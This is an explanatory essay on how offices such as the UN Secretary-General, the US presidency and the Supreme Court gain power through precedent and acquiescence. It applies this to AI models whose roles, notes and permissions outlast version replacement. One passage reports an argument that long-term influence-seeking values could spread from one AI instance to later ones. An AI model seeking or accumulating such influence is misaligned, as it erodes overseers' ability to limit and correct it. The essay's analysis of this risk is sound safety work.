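# How offices accumulate power while their holders change, and what this implies for replacing AI models

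## How power can belong to an office, and why this bears on AI models

An office can gain power over generations even though each person who holds it leaves. The 1945 Charter of the United Nations made the Secretary-General "the chief administrative officer of the Organization", and Ravndal (2015), in *A Force for Peace*, asks how a post with that description came to matter so much in world politics. It did so largely through "good offices", the Secretary-General's use of the position to help governments settle a dispute. The Charter never uses the phrase. In *Breaking Free*, the international lawyer Aoife O'Donoghue traces how successive Secretaries-General built the practice, often by acting first and winning acceptance afterwards.

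Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, involved himself in the 1946 dispute over Soviet troops in northern Iran before anyone had asked him to, and the Security Council then gave him a task in it. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, went further in 1954. The General Assembly told him to negotiate the release of American airmen held by China, but its resolution also condemned the Chinese government, which made talks on those terms nearly hopeless. Hammarskjöld assured Beijing that it could accept his help without accepting the condemnation. Diplomats call this the Peking formula, and a later study, *Can the UN Secretary-General Say "No"*, discusses it in connection with the attempts of Javier Pérez de Cuéllar and Kofi Annan to resolve the Iraq crises. Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) describes how Kurt Waldheim appealed to Iran and Iraq to stop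 fighting in September 1980 and only then encouraged the Council to meet. The Council adopted a resolution supporting what he had already done. In 2001 Annan, the seventh Secretary-General, said of Hammarskjöld, "I suspect he would envy me the discretion I enjoy".

Some governments resisted the office's growing power. The Soviet Union boycotted Lie after he took a public position on the Korean War, which hastened his retirement, and it campaigned unsuccessfully to replace Hammarskjöld with a committee of three after his intervention in the Congo. Boutros Boutros-Ghali lost his chance of a second term after clashing with Washington over Bosnia. Annan also had a personal stake in his account of how freely he could act, and O'Donoghue concedes that nobody can quantify how much Hammarskjöld's success owed to his personality. She gives Hammarskjöld the most credit for expanding the office's role,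 while Barnes argues that Lie had already set precedents that gave the post its political character. Either way, later Secretaries-General relied on that political role after the person who had established it was gone. Annan (2006) wrote that, for better or worse, people had come to see the role as primarily political.

### The office and its holder

An *office* is a position with powers and duties that exists apart from whoever holds it, and a *holder* is the person who occupies it for a time. In *Toward a Theory of Office* (2025), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter complains that his discipline has mostly ignored the idea or reduced it to a job title. He bases his own account on the separability of office and person, arguing that constitutions and laws delegate powers to offices rather than to named people. For example, the American drug law of 1938 gives the power to approve new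 medicines to "the Secretary", meaning whoever heads the relevant department. Officials have since delegated that power to career staff in 33 positions at the Food and Drug Administration, and it stays with the position when the person in it resigns.

The sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin described an office as "a thing borrowed". In his view, the state lends the office's powers to the holder, who may use them for a time but never owns them. Carpenter finds a similar conviction much earlier in Ivo, bishop of Chartres, whom King Philip I of France imprisoned in 1092. When Ivo's allies planned to free him by force, he rebuked them, saying that he had not become bishop by arms and should not recover the bishopric by arms. People nevertheless bought, sold and inherited offices for centuries, despite the doctrine that nobody may own one.

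*Rotation* is the regular replacement of officeholders by election, term limit, retirement or dismissal. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 lets the people make their officers "return to private life" at set times, to keep those with authority "from becoming oppressors". Rotation is a sensible safeguard against the danger that a person in office becomes an oppressor, but it does nothing about powers the office has gained in the meantime, because the next officer receives them along with the post.

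Such gains can last through *precedent*, a past decision or act that people treat as a reason to decide or act the same way again. They can also last through *acquiescence*, which occurs when people who could object do not, and others later read this as consent. O'Donoghue reasons from acquiescence in the case of Cyprus, where Annan went beyond mediation, wrote a settlement himself and had it put to the voters in a referendum. The Greek Cypriots rejected the plan, but no member of the Security Council had criticised a Secretary-General's conduct in Cyprus, and she infers that the Council accepted the wider role. Long acquiescence is one way for an office to acquire a *prerogative*, a power it may use without asking anyone's permission.

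*Institutional memory* is what an organisation retains in records, routines and long-serving staff after individuals leave. The first United States Congress provided for it in 1789, when it gave the Secretary of War charge of all the records, books and papers in his office and created a chief clerk to keep them. The sociologist Max Weber later made such files central to his account of bureaucratic power. Other assets leave with the holder. Margaret Thatcher trusted Pérez de Cuéllar during the Falklands war of 1982 because he had led the UN's observers at the 1980 elections in Rhodesia and had seen how Britain brought a colony to independence. His successor could take over the Peking formula, but not the trust that came from this experience.

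### Why a deployed model usually does not learn from its work

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's AI assistants, consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its *weights*. Training adjusts these numbers, and when it ends the developer fixes them. From then on they determine how the model responds to any input. A *model version* is one trained set of weights, which the developer later replaces with a successor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the usual sequence with an invented coding assistant. The developer trains it on code up to a cutoff date, freezes the weights, evaluates it for safety and capability, and releases it. Users then work with the same system for months.

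Such a model can still adapt within a conversation, since its input includes the earlier part of the conversation, but its weights don't change. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because the model loses everything it picked up when the conversation ends. One reason developers keep the weights fixed is that a model that keeps training on new experience tends to lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the workarounds companies use, such as blending new data with old or adding a thin layer of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones.

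Many AI systems contain more than a model. An *agent* is an AI model set up to carry out tasks using tools, usually with stored instructions and records. Its *external state* is everything outside the weights that it relies on, such as notes, logs, instructions and code. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that stored memory and the text the model is given can together substitute for changes to the weights for most practical purposes. The post is an argument, not an experiment, but if it is right, an agent could behave next month as though it had learned from this month, without any change to its weights.

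An AI system's *role* is the job, permissions and connections that people give it, whichever model version fills it. A company might let an assistant read customers' accounts and issue refunds, then put a newer model behind the same assistant without changing either permission. Such a role looks much like an office, but Carpenter would object to equating the two. He insists that the public can see where an office is and what it is for, that its holder owes duties to the people who depend on it, and that those people can complain, demand reasons and sometimes get the holder removed. AI roles may have little of this. They do share what he calls separability, meaning that the powers belong to the position and the occupant can change. The lack of accountability probably makes it easier for power to build up unnoticed, because accountability helps limit power in human offices.

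### The fixed-weights argument and the reply from institutions

These facts about models support a reassuring argument.

1. Power changes people because they learn from wielding it. Officials discover what they can get away with, become used to deference and come to want more.
2. A model with fixed weights does not learn in this way. However often it uses its authority, its weights remain what they were on the day of release.
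3. Developers soon replace each version with another, so no version holds power for long.
4. Therefore the effects of power cannot build up in AI models.

People can learn bad habits from their jobs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about models that would keep learning after release, points out that people whose income depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and that those who sell or negotiate for a living often become better at manipulating others. These examples are analogies rather than measurements, and they concern incentives more than power. Models do not learn this way at present, but that may change. The post argues that a model trained on the job would become more like whatever scores well in that job, though it considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will release models to the public with no bound on this drift.

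Replacing a model may also remove less than it seems to. The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which companies keep a learning system in-house and release frequent snapshots of it, each a drop-in substitute for the last. Each new snapshot would contain what the earlier ones had learned. Even if a model's weights are frozen, an organisation that changes versions wants its work to continue without a break, so it has a reason to give the new version the old one's notes and access.

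Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because it needs the further assumption that power has lasting effects only by changing the mind of whoever holds it. The institutional reply is that this assumption is false, because an office can gain power even if no holder learns anything. For example, one Secretary-General acts without instructions, the Council endorses the act or lets it pass, and clerks file the letters. Years later, another Secretary-General or a lawyer on his staff finds the letters and builds on them. None of this requires anyone's character to change. Even if every Secretary-General had lost his memory each night, the files, the staff and the expectations of governments would still have let him learn each morning what his predecessors had established. An AI agent that reads its notes at the start of each session is in much the same position.

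A defender of the fixed-weights argument can correctly answer that the staff learn, and so do the governments that grow used to an active Secretary-General. But the objection to the argument requires only that the gains in power lie outside the holder. Whether the argument holds for AI models therefore depends on what surrounds a model and survives its replacement. That is a factual question, and the UN example shows only that gains can survive a change of holder.

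### Appetite, means and selection

The claim that "power builds up" in an office may mean that the holder comes to want more power, that the office gains more means of exercising it, or that the office selects or shapes holders who use its power fully.

The Massachusetts framers feared an officeholder's appetite for power, and the fixed-weights argument is also about appetite. The history of the Secretary-General gives little support to the idea that appetite explains the office's growth. Lie was already intervening unasked in his first year. Later Secretaries-General seem to have been able to do more before the objections of others stopped them. O'Donoghue writes that after Hammarskjöld such censure no longer paralysed the holder, and she likens the Greek Cypriot leaders' attacks on Annan in 2004 to Khrushchev's on Hammarskjöld. The comparison makes the later office look more secure than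 it was, since Cyprus has no veto in the Security Council, and a country with one could still deny a Secretary-General a second term, as happened to Boutros-Ghali. Still, Annan's greater room to act can be explained without supposing that he was hungrier for power than Lie.

An office's means are the powers, precedents, records, staff and access that a new holder finds on arrival. At the UN, one of these is the exchange of letters between the Secretary-General and the Security Council. In 1999 Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote to the Council that he had decided to appoint an envoy for the peace process in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a further exchange of letters supplied the mandate. According to Global Observatory, this procedure spares the Council from negotiating and voting on a resolution, which any permanent member can obstruct. Every later Secretary-General inherits the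 procedure, though a timid one may not use it.

Selection concerns who reaches an office, who keeps it, and what the office rewards them for doing. Carpenter quotes a passage of Plato's *Laws* in which factions fight over offices and the winners then try to keep out anyone who would overturn the arrangement. He also cites evidence that an office's terms shape conduct, as when US federal prosecutors brought fewer prosecutions after a fixed salary replaced their fee for each one. Selection can also work against the use of power. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, on the contest to succeed António Guterres, describes how the five veto-wielding members of the Security Council have the final say over who becomes Secretary-General. They have little reason to choose someone who promises to defy them. At the UN, then, the office's means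 grew while selection, if it had any effect, probably favoured caution.

The human evidence covers some of these better than others. It is richest on means, because historians can date and count the statutes, rulings, budgets and files that survive. Selection is harder to study, since a researcher needs to know about the people who did not get the post as well as those who did. Appetite is the hardest, because a holder who claims more power than his predecessor may want it more or may only have found it easier to take, and the history of an office can seldom show which.

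For AI models the order of difficulty is different. Means can pass to a new version through notes and permissions, without any change to the weights. Selection happens whenever developers keep one version and drop another, and it could affect appetite too. The post on continual learning reports the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that long-term influence-seeking values are especially likely to spread from one AI instance to later ones, because they give an instance a motive to spread them. Fixed weights prevent a version from acquiring an appetite for power as people can, through lasting lessons from using it, but they don't limit how much authority its role has gathered. Evidence that a court or a presidency gained means therefore can't settle whether a model wants power, and the means attached to a model's role still need checking even after a reassuring finding about what the model wants.

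## How a president's act becomes a power of the presidency

The United States Constitution lists the powers of Congress in detail but describes the president's only briefly. It makes him commander in chief without specifying what authority goes with the title, and he shares several other powers with the Senate, such as making treaties and appointing ambassadors. Moe and Howell argue in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* that presidents gain from this vagueness, because their ability to act alone rests on powers the Constitution leaves unspecified. A president who wants to do something new can often find a plausible legal argument for it and act before anyone else has decided whether the argument is right.

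If Congress does not stop a president's act, it may become a lasting power of the office. Lawyers in the executive branch write down what the president did and why they thought it lawful. Years later, another president's lawyers face a similar question and cite the document. Their president may belong to the other party and may have criticised the original act, but he still inherits the argument for it.

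### Frankfurter's gloss

The best-known defence of treating past practice as law comes from the Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. No statute gave Truman this power, and Congress had decided against granting a similar one in 1947. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three.

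Justice Felix Frankfurter voted with the majority but wrote separately that it was a mistake to read only the words of the Constitution and ignore "the gloss which life has written upon them". He meant that the way presidents have actually governed can show what "executive power" means. For a practice to count, presidents had to have followed it systematically and without a break for a long time, with Congress's knowledge, and nobody could have questioned it before. He also warned that practice could not override the Constitution or a statute. He found only three earlier seizures comparable to Truman's, all from the second half of 1941, and concluded that they were too few to establish such a practice.

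Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the same case treated Congress's silence differently. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. He called the cases where Congress has done neither a "zone of twilight", and wrote that Congress's inaction may, at least in practice, invite a president to act on his own responsibility.

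The Supreme Court relied on this kind of silence in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). President Ronald Reagan had suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran to carry out the settlement that his predecessor, Jimmy Carter, had reached to end the hostage crisis. No statute authorised the suspension, but the Court upheld it because presidents had long settled claims against foreign governments and Congress had generally gone along with this.

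### When silence counts as consent

Bradley and Morrison's *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (2012) examines what lawyers mean when they claim that Congress acquiesced. Some mean that Congress agreed with the president about what the Constitution allows. Others mean that Congress waived a right it might have defended. People may since have come to rely on the arrangement, or Congress may have got something in return. The difference matters because Congress may choose not to fight over one operation, and so waive its objection to that operation, without accepting any general principle. Bradley and Morrison find that the evidence for acquiescence is sometimes only the absence of a visible objection.

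Treating Congress's silence as consent assumes that Congress would have objected if it thought the president was taking its powers. James Madison expected each branch to have both the means and the motive to resist the others. Bradley and Morrison think this is a poor description of the modern Congress. To defend its powers, a member must persuade majorities in both houses, and then two-thirds of each if the president vetoes the bill, for a benefit shared with every colleague and successor. Members also tend to be more loyal to their party than to Congress as an institution, so those in the president's party have a reason to stay quiet. A president can object to a bill alone, with a statement or a veto, so his silence is better evidence of consent than Congress's.

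Bradley and Morrison would still have lawyers consider practice, and would give it more weight when it is old and when presidents and legislators of both parties have supported it. They would also look for objections outside enacted laws, since a committee report or a resolution of one house can show that Congress did not agree, even if it has no legal force.

Courts have sometimes set aside a long practice. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress, or sometimes one house alone, cancel an executive decision without sending the president a bill to sign. Congress had written such provisions into hundreds of laws since the 1930s. The Court thought the Constitution was clear enough to make the practice irrelevant, though it also noted that eleven presidents had objected to the device. The ruling weakened Congress by removing a tool meant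 to make it easier to object to executive decisions, and it still affects the war powers dispute.

### Military force without a vote of Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Truman sent American forces to defend South Korea in June 1950 and never asked Congress for a declaration. Napolitano recalls in *The Normalcy of US Wars*, a column hostile to presidential war-making, that Truman called the conflict a "police action" although he committed hundreds of thousands of troops. The State Department supplied a legal memorandum listing 85 earlier occasions on which presidents had used force without a declaration. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin answered that most were fights with pirates, small naval landings, or pursuits of bandits and cattle rustlers over the Mexican border. The list supported Truman's decision only if the practice was defined broadly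 as using force abroad, because it contained almost no precedent for fighting a large war without a declaration.

Korea then became a precedent for much smaller operations. The Office of Legal Counsel, a part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the president and the rest of the executive branch, put the power into general terms. In 1992, when President George H. W. Bush sent troops to Somalia, the office concluded that a president may commit troops and take military action to protect "important national interests" without prior approval from Congress. It cited earlier attorneys general and its own past advice. In a 1994 opinion on Haiti, under President Bill Clinton, the office described the power as existing at least where Congress had not specifically restricted it, which made congressional silence part of the legal test. The office also asked whether the expected nature,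 scope and duration of the deployment would make it a war in the constitutional sense.

By 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel had a long record of military operations to draw on. Its *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*, which concerned a possible attack on Iraq, reviews operations as recent as the 1998 strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, sets out what it calls the current test, and applies that test to Iraq.

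The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) is an orderly example of the method. President Barack Obama ordered airstrikes on 19 March 2011 to enforce a no-fly zone that the UN Security Council had authorised. He reported to Congress within 48 hours, and the office put its earlier advice in writing on 1 April. The legal analysis takes its framework from the office's own earlier opinions and "other historical precedents". It cites the Somalia and Haiti opinions, along with Frankfurter's phrase about gloss as quoted in a later Supreme Court decision. The office had to decide whether the operation served important national interests and was limited enough not to need a vote of Congress. It identified the interests as stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the Security Council. It considered the operation limited because the United States would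 send no ground forces, except perhaps for search and rescue, and expected few casualties.

A president can easily pass the half of the test that requires an important interest, because the president's lawyers may find one even in the UN's credibility, which is far removed from repelling an attack. The main constraint is therefore the other half, the limit on scope. In a 2014 opinion on strikes against the Islamic State, the office acknowledged that a president must get approval from Congress if an operation's nature, scope and duration amount to war. Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* describes this as the only limit the office has acknowledged on a president's use of force without Congress. Even when applying this limit, the office compares the operation with past practice, so each operation that Congress tolerates makes the next one of similar size easier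 to defend.

The opinion on Venezuela, apparently the latest in this line to be made public, was written in December 2025 as legal advice for the operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured him on 3 January 2026, and ten days later the Justice Department released a heavily redacted version. JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026) reports that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, applied the same two questions about national interest and scope. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that the 22-page opinion lists five reasons for using the military, including the drug-trafficking indictment against Maduro and the chance that the arresting officers would meet armed resistance.

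Gaiser also cited extensively a 1989 opinion by William Barr, then head of the same office, according to the Californian news station KION. Barr had concluded that the FBI could arrest fugitives abroad even when doing so broke international law, which required him to reject an opinion the office had given in 1980. The Venezuela opinion combined this precedent about arrests with the precedents about limited military action to support removing a sitting head of state by force.

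A critic writing for Just Security, a site on law and national security, notices another change. In earlier opinions the office itself found that the operation was not a war, but Gaiser wrote only that the president "likely could conclude" this. If later lawyers copy his wording, the office will have gone from applying the limit to advising that the president may apply it himself. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* argues that the raid crossed even the office's own threshold because it was an attack on another state, meant to remove its leader, with a high risk of escalation. The opinion did contain limits. KION reports that Gaiser required the force to be proportional to the needs of the arrest, and that his office had not assessed whether Maduro posed enough of a threat to justify an attack on Venezuela itself.

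Eight weeks after the raid, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Anderson (2026) judged in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* that the attack pushed even the executive branch's generous view of presidential power to its limits. In the 76 years since Korea, the legal argument had gone from a list of incidents to a general formula with a limit, and then to a version that let the president decide whether he had reached the limit. That is close to a prerogative, though its legal basis remains in dispute.

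### How often government lawyers depart from their own opinions

This process would break down if each new set of lawyers felt free to disregard earlier opinions. Trevor Morrison, who had worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, read all 1,191 of its publicly available opinions from January 1977, when Carter took office, to January 2010, a year into Obama's presidency. His paper, *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (Columbia Law School, 2010), reports that the office rarely departs from its earlier opinions. The period covers six presidents and four changes of party in the White House, so loyalty to one administration cannot explain the result.

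The finding is limited because the office does not publish everything it writes, and it may withhold opinions that would embarrass a later administration. A count of opinions also misses cases in which a president goes around the office. In 2011 the air war in Libya passed the 60 days that the law allows for hostilities without approval from Congress. Truthout's *Two Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate* reports that Caroline Krass, the acting head of the office, advised that the air war did amount to hostilities, so the law required Obama to end or reduce it. He preferred the view of other lawyers in his administration and carried on. The opinion Krass had signed in April, which said he could start the operation, entered the public record as precedent.

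Morrison thinks the office should follow its old opinions, and that it owes special deference to precedents about presidential power because these help form the practice that courts later consult. Dehn (2010), in *Institutional Advocacy, Constitutional Obligations, and Professional Responsibilities*, replies that the office interprets the law in the executive's favour. If its lawyers do this consistently, following precedent preserves their errors along with their insights. The Attorney General, the president or the office itself can overrule an opinion, but Morrison notes that many of the questions it addresses are unlikely ever to reach a court.

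Dehn, a former Army lawyer, also describes how Army legal offices kept files of old opinions and searched them whenever a new request came in. Military lawyers moved on often, but career civil servants stayed and remembered past advice. An office that changed its advice with every change of staff would have lost credibility with the commanders it advised. A lawyer almost always needed higher approval to withdraw a permission given in an earlier opinion, although a plain legal error was usually enough to get it. This is one man's experience, and he does not claim that the Office of Legal Counsel follows the same procedure, but it suggests why permissions may outlast the lawyers who gave them.

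In 2026 the office concluded that executive privilege, the president's claim to keep internal communications from Congress, may cover his exchanges with private advisers (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026, *What OLC's Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector*). Another opinion that year allowed soldiers to arrest trespassers just outside the military zones on the Mexican border. CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing* notes that the opinion is only advisory and sets no legal precedent. Courts may therefore ignore it, but Morrison's evidence suggests that successors inside the executive branch will probably follow it. Gaiser may soon leave for a judgeship, though Fidell and Lepper (2026), in *On the Gaiser Nomination*, oppose his appointment and point to his role in justifying the Iran war and a campaign of strikes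 on boats. His opinions will stay in the files whether or not he gets the post.

### A model in which authority keeps growing

Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023), in *Executive Absolutism*, ask whether this kind of growth needs anyone to behave badly. Their mathematical model has two main players, a politician who wants more authority (usually a chief executive) and a body that can refuse it (usually a court). That body has principled reasons to limit the executive but also wants her to be able to deal with crises.

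The game runs over many periods. In each one, the executive may claim more authority than she already holds, and the court then rules on the claim. If the court approves, she keeps the new authority and can build on it in the next period. The court is free to rule against her at any time, and once it does, her authority never grows again.

The main result is that the court is always willing to approve some further executive authority, because it cares about the executive's ability to respond to disruptions. In the 2020 version of the paper, Howell and colleagues put the point more strongly, writing that concern about present and future crises "invariably" compromises one branch's commitment to limiting another. Vigorous electoral competition does not prevent this in their model. Authority accumulates even if the court is neither corrupt nor deceived, because each approval is reasonable given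 what the court values.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the published model, shows how this can happen. Suppose an executive's authority is 40 on a scale of 100, and she claims 10 more points each year. The court believes that each increase does slightly more harm than good, for a net loss of 1 unit. It also believes there is a 10 per cent chance that an emergency next year would make a further grant of authority worth 30 units. Refusing now would permanently rule out that grant.

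- If the court refuses, it loses nothing now but gives up the chance to help in an emergency. Its result is 0.
- If the court approves, it loses 1 unit and keeps a prospect worth 3 units (10 per cent of 30). Its result is 2.

The court approves, and authority rises to 50. If the year passes quietly, the court faces the same choice with the same numbers. After five quiet years, authority is 90, and the court has approved five increases that it would have refused on their merits alone.

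In the illustration, any of three changes would stop the growth. If the chance of an emergency fell below 1 in 30, the prospect of using the power in one would be worth less than the loss, and the court would refuse. The court would also refuse if it could reverse its refusal later, since it could then say no today and yes when the emergency came. Growth would also stop if the court put no value on the executive's power to handle crises, though few people would want such a court.

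The model's weakest assumption, as a description of the United States, is that refusals are permanent. When a real court rejects a claim, Congress can still grant the power by statute, and a president can return with a different legal argument. The model also gives the court a larger role than it has had in disputes over war. Executive Functions notes that courts have never helped define the limits there. The nearest thing to the model's court is the Office of Legal Counsel, whose head the president appoints. The argument is therefore best read as a reason a well-meaning check might fail, not as an estimate of how fast presidential power grows.

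### Claims that failed and powers that Congress took back

Presidents' claims to new power sometimes fail. During the Korean War, Truman claimed the power to seize steel mills and the power to fight without a declaration of war. Both claims were doubtful, but only the claim about steel failed, and he returned the mills in 1952. The mill owners could sue over their property, and Congress had already refused to create the power he used to seize the mills. The claim to fight without a declaration met no such obstacle and became a precedent.

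Congress took back some power in the 1970s. After Vietnam, it passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. The law requires a president to report to Congress when he sends forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, though he may take up to 30 more days if needed to withdraw them safely. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required presidents to declare an emergency before using emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allowed economic measures only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that came largely from abroad.

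These laws changed what presidents do. Obama reported on Libya within 48 hours, as the War Powers Resolution requires, and his lawyers had to argue about the meaning of "hostilities" because the law contains that word. But presidents have also learned to interpret the limits, and Congress has probably lost one way of enforcing them. The resolution allowed Congress to order a withdrawal by a vote of both houses that did not go to the president. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha*, most lawyers doubt that such a vote is binding.

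The 2026 war with Iran tested the 1973 War Powers Resolution. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump is waging an illegal, costly war in Iran* (2026) describes how President Donald Trump suggested that an April ceasefire had stopped the law's 60-day clock, although nothing in the law provides for this. Alaska Native News' *Senate Dems Demand Release of Legal Opinion Behind Trump Lie* reports that Democratic senators asked to see the Office of Legal Counsel opinion behind the administration's claim that the war had "terminated". In June both houses passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw, but he ignored it. In September, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*, campaigners were urging Congress to sue, and a resolution that would require the Speaker of the House to do so had been pending since July. Molly Nixon's *25 Years of the Post–9/11 War Powers Presidency*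 (2026) argues that Congress should replace the 1973 law.

The June vote did not end the war, but it may matter for the precedent. Frankfurter required a practice that nobody had questioned, and both houses questioned this one. Under Bradley and Morrison's approach, the vote is evidence that Congress did not acquiesce, whether or not it had legal force. A future president's lawyers may still list Iran among the wars that presidents fought without approval and dismiss the vote as a gesture. Executive Functions notes that Congress has constrained presidents over Vietnam, Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, but that it rarely does so and tends to wait for a disaster.

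The clearest recent defeat for a president concerned tariffs. In 2025 Trump became the first president to impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He put duties of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on most goods from China, citing illegal drugs. He then put duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from almost every trading partner, citing trade deficits. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026 six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act gives the president no power to impose tariffs.

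The government had conceded that a president has no inherent power to set tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended on the phrase "regulate … importation". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing. The government could not point to any other law in which it did. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

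Three of the six justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic and political importance. They found it significant that no president had used the act this way in nearly fifty years, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the other three, including Justice Elena Kagan, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

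The dispute over precedent shows that a single earlier act can come close to creating a power. President Nixon imposed a temporary import surcharge in 1971, and a specialised appeals court upheld it in 1975 under an older law that used the same words as IEEPA. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that Congress would have understood those words to include tariffs when it passed IEEPA in 1977. The majority answered that one limited ruling from an intermediate court did not settle their meaning. It also confined *Dames & Moore* to its own facts, so Trump could not rely on the approval that Reagan had won from congressional silence.

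The ruling contradicts the strongest version of the growth thesis, since the Court rejected a large claim that a president made in the name of an emergency. But it fits the view that offices gain power in steps, because Trump's claim was far larger than any earlier one under the act and had no chain of precedents behind it. The ruling was also not final in the way Howell and colleagues assume, because Congress could still authorise such tariffs, and other laws already allow narrower ones. The lower courts had left the tariffs in force during the case, so the president used the power for most of a year before losing it.

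### The objection to reasoning from practice

Griffin, in *Against Historical Practice*, objects to the whole method of deriving law from past incidents. He argues that its defenders cannot tell lawyers and officials how many incidents are enough. Frankfurter thought three seizures too few and the State Department thought 85 uses of force plenty, but neither had a rule for deciding. Griffin also complains that lawyers take incidents out of context, whereas a historian would ask what each president was facing and what people at the time understood him to be claiming. He sees the result as constitutional change without formal amendment, which the method's defenders seldom acknowledge. In his own theory, government actions become valid law only after they have become institutionalised in the constitutional order, so repetition alone would not be enough.

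Bradley and Morrison accept that it is hard to decide how broadly to describe a practice, but they answer that anyone who reasons from precedent, including a judge, has the same difficulty. The text on presidential power is also so thin that interpreters need other guidance. The Supreme Court gave a further reason for relying on practice in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), a case about Obama's appointments of officials while the Senate was on a short break. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the Court should hesitate to upset working arrangements that the president and Congress had reached. Obama lost because the break was too short. Yet the Court relied on past practice to confirm that presidents may make such appointments during longer breaks in a session, which left the presidency with a firmer power than before.

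This answer works best when a court decides which incidents count, as in *Noel Canning*, since the judges gain nothing from the president's claim. It is much weaker for war powers, where lawyers who work for the president make that decision and also decide whether Congress consented. Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* objects to this, arguing that "self-serving legal opinions" cannot justify so large a departure from the Constitution's division of authority. Bradley and Morrison's own analysis offers some support for this objection. They argue that if Congress does not defend its powers as Madison expected, courts may have more reason to review these disputes.

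## How courts enlarge their authority through their own rulings

The US Supreme Court can stop a president, as it did over steel mills and tariffs, but it began with little power. Unlike a president, who can send troops before anyone objects, a court must wait for someone to bring it a case, and it relies on other officials to carry out its judgment. Alexander Hamilton expected the Court to have no influence over "the sword or the purse". John Jay, the first Chief Justice, refused to return to the post in 1800 because he doubted that the federal courts would ever win the public's confidence.

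*The authority of Supreme Court precedent* (Fowler and Jeon, 2008) reports legal historians' view that nineteenth-century justices answered such doubts by strengthening *stare decisis* (Latin for "to stand by things decided"), the rule that courts follow earlier decisions. Lower courts must follow Supreme Court decisions. The Supreme Court normally follows its own decisions too, but a majority of justices can overrule one if they find strong enough reasons.

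A judge who follows an earlier decision she thinks is mistaken gives up some power over the case in front of her. In exchange, her own decisions carry weight after she retires, because later judges follow the same rule. The losing side also finds it harder to dismiss the judgment as one person's preference, so it is probably more willing to obey. That willingness matters a great deal to a court that cannot enforce its own judgments.

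### How one ruling leads to more cases

Precedent can also give a court more to decide. In *On Law, Politics, and Judicialization*, the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet (2002) describes a feedback loop between precedent and judicial power. He explains it through path dependence, a process in which early steps make some later steps easier and others harder.

1. Two parties disagree about what a rule requires, and one of them goes to court.
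2. The judge has to decide even if the rule is unclear, and has to give reasons. Those reasons settle part of what the rule means.
3. Because courts follow precedent, the reasons matter to people who had no part in the case. They rewrite contracts and change their plans to fit the ruling.
4. Lawyers notice what the ruling left open, and clients who might benefit bring new cases based on it.
5. Judges answer the new questions, and each answer gives more people something to rely on or dispute.

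Suppose a court rules that a landlord must return a tenant's deposit unless he has listed the damage in writing. Landlords start making lists, and tenants sue over whether a text message counts as writing, or whether a list is valid if it arrives a month late. After ten years the court has produced a small code on deposits that no legislature passed, although each judge was only trying to follow the previous case.

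The loop depends on precedent, because outsiders would have little reason to plan around a ruling that bound only the parties. It slows when the law becomes clear enough for people to settle their disputes without a judge. A rising number of cases is weak evidence for the loop, since trade, population growth and legislation also produce disputes. Later rulings that extend an earlier one to people or questions it had not covered would be better evidence.

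### From *Marbury* to *Cooper*

The Supreme Court made its best-known claim to power in a case about a minor job. In 1801, in the last days of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in Washington. Nobody delivered the document he needed to take up the post, and the new Secretary of State, James Madison, then withheld it. Marbury went straight to the Supreme Court and asked it to order Madison to deliver the document.

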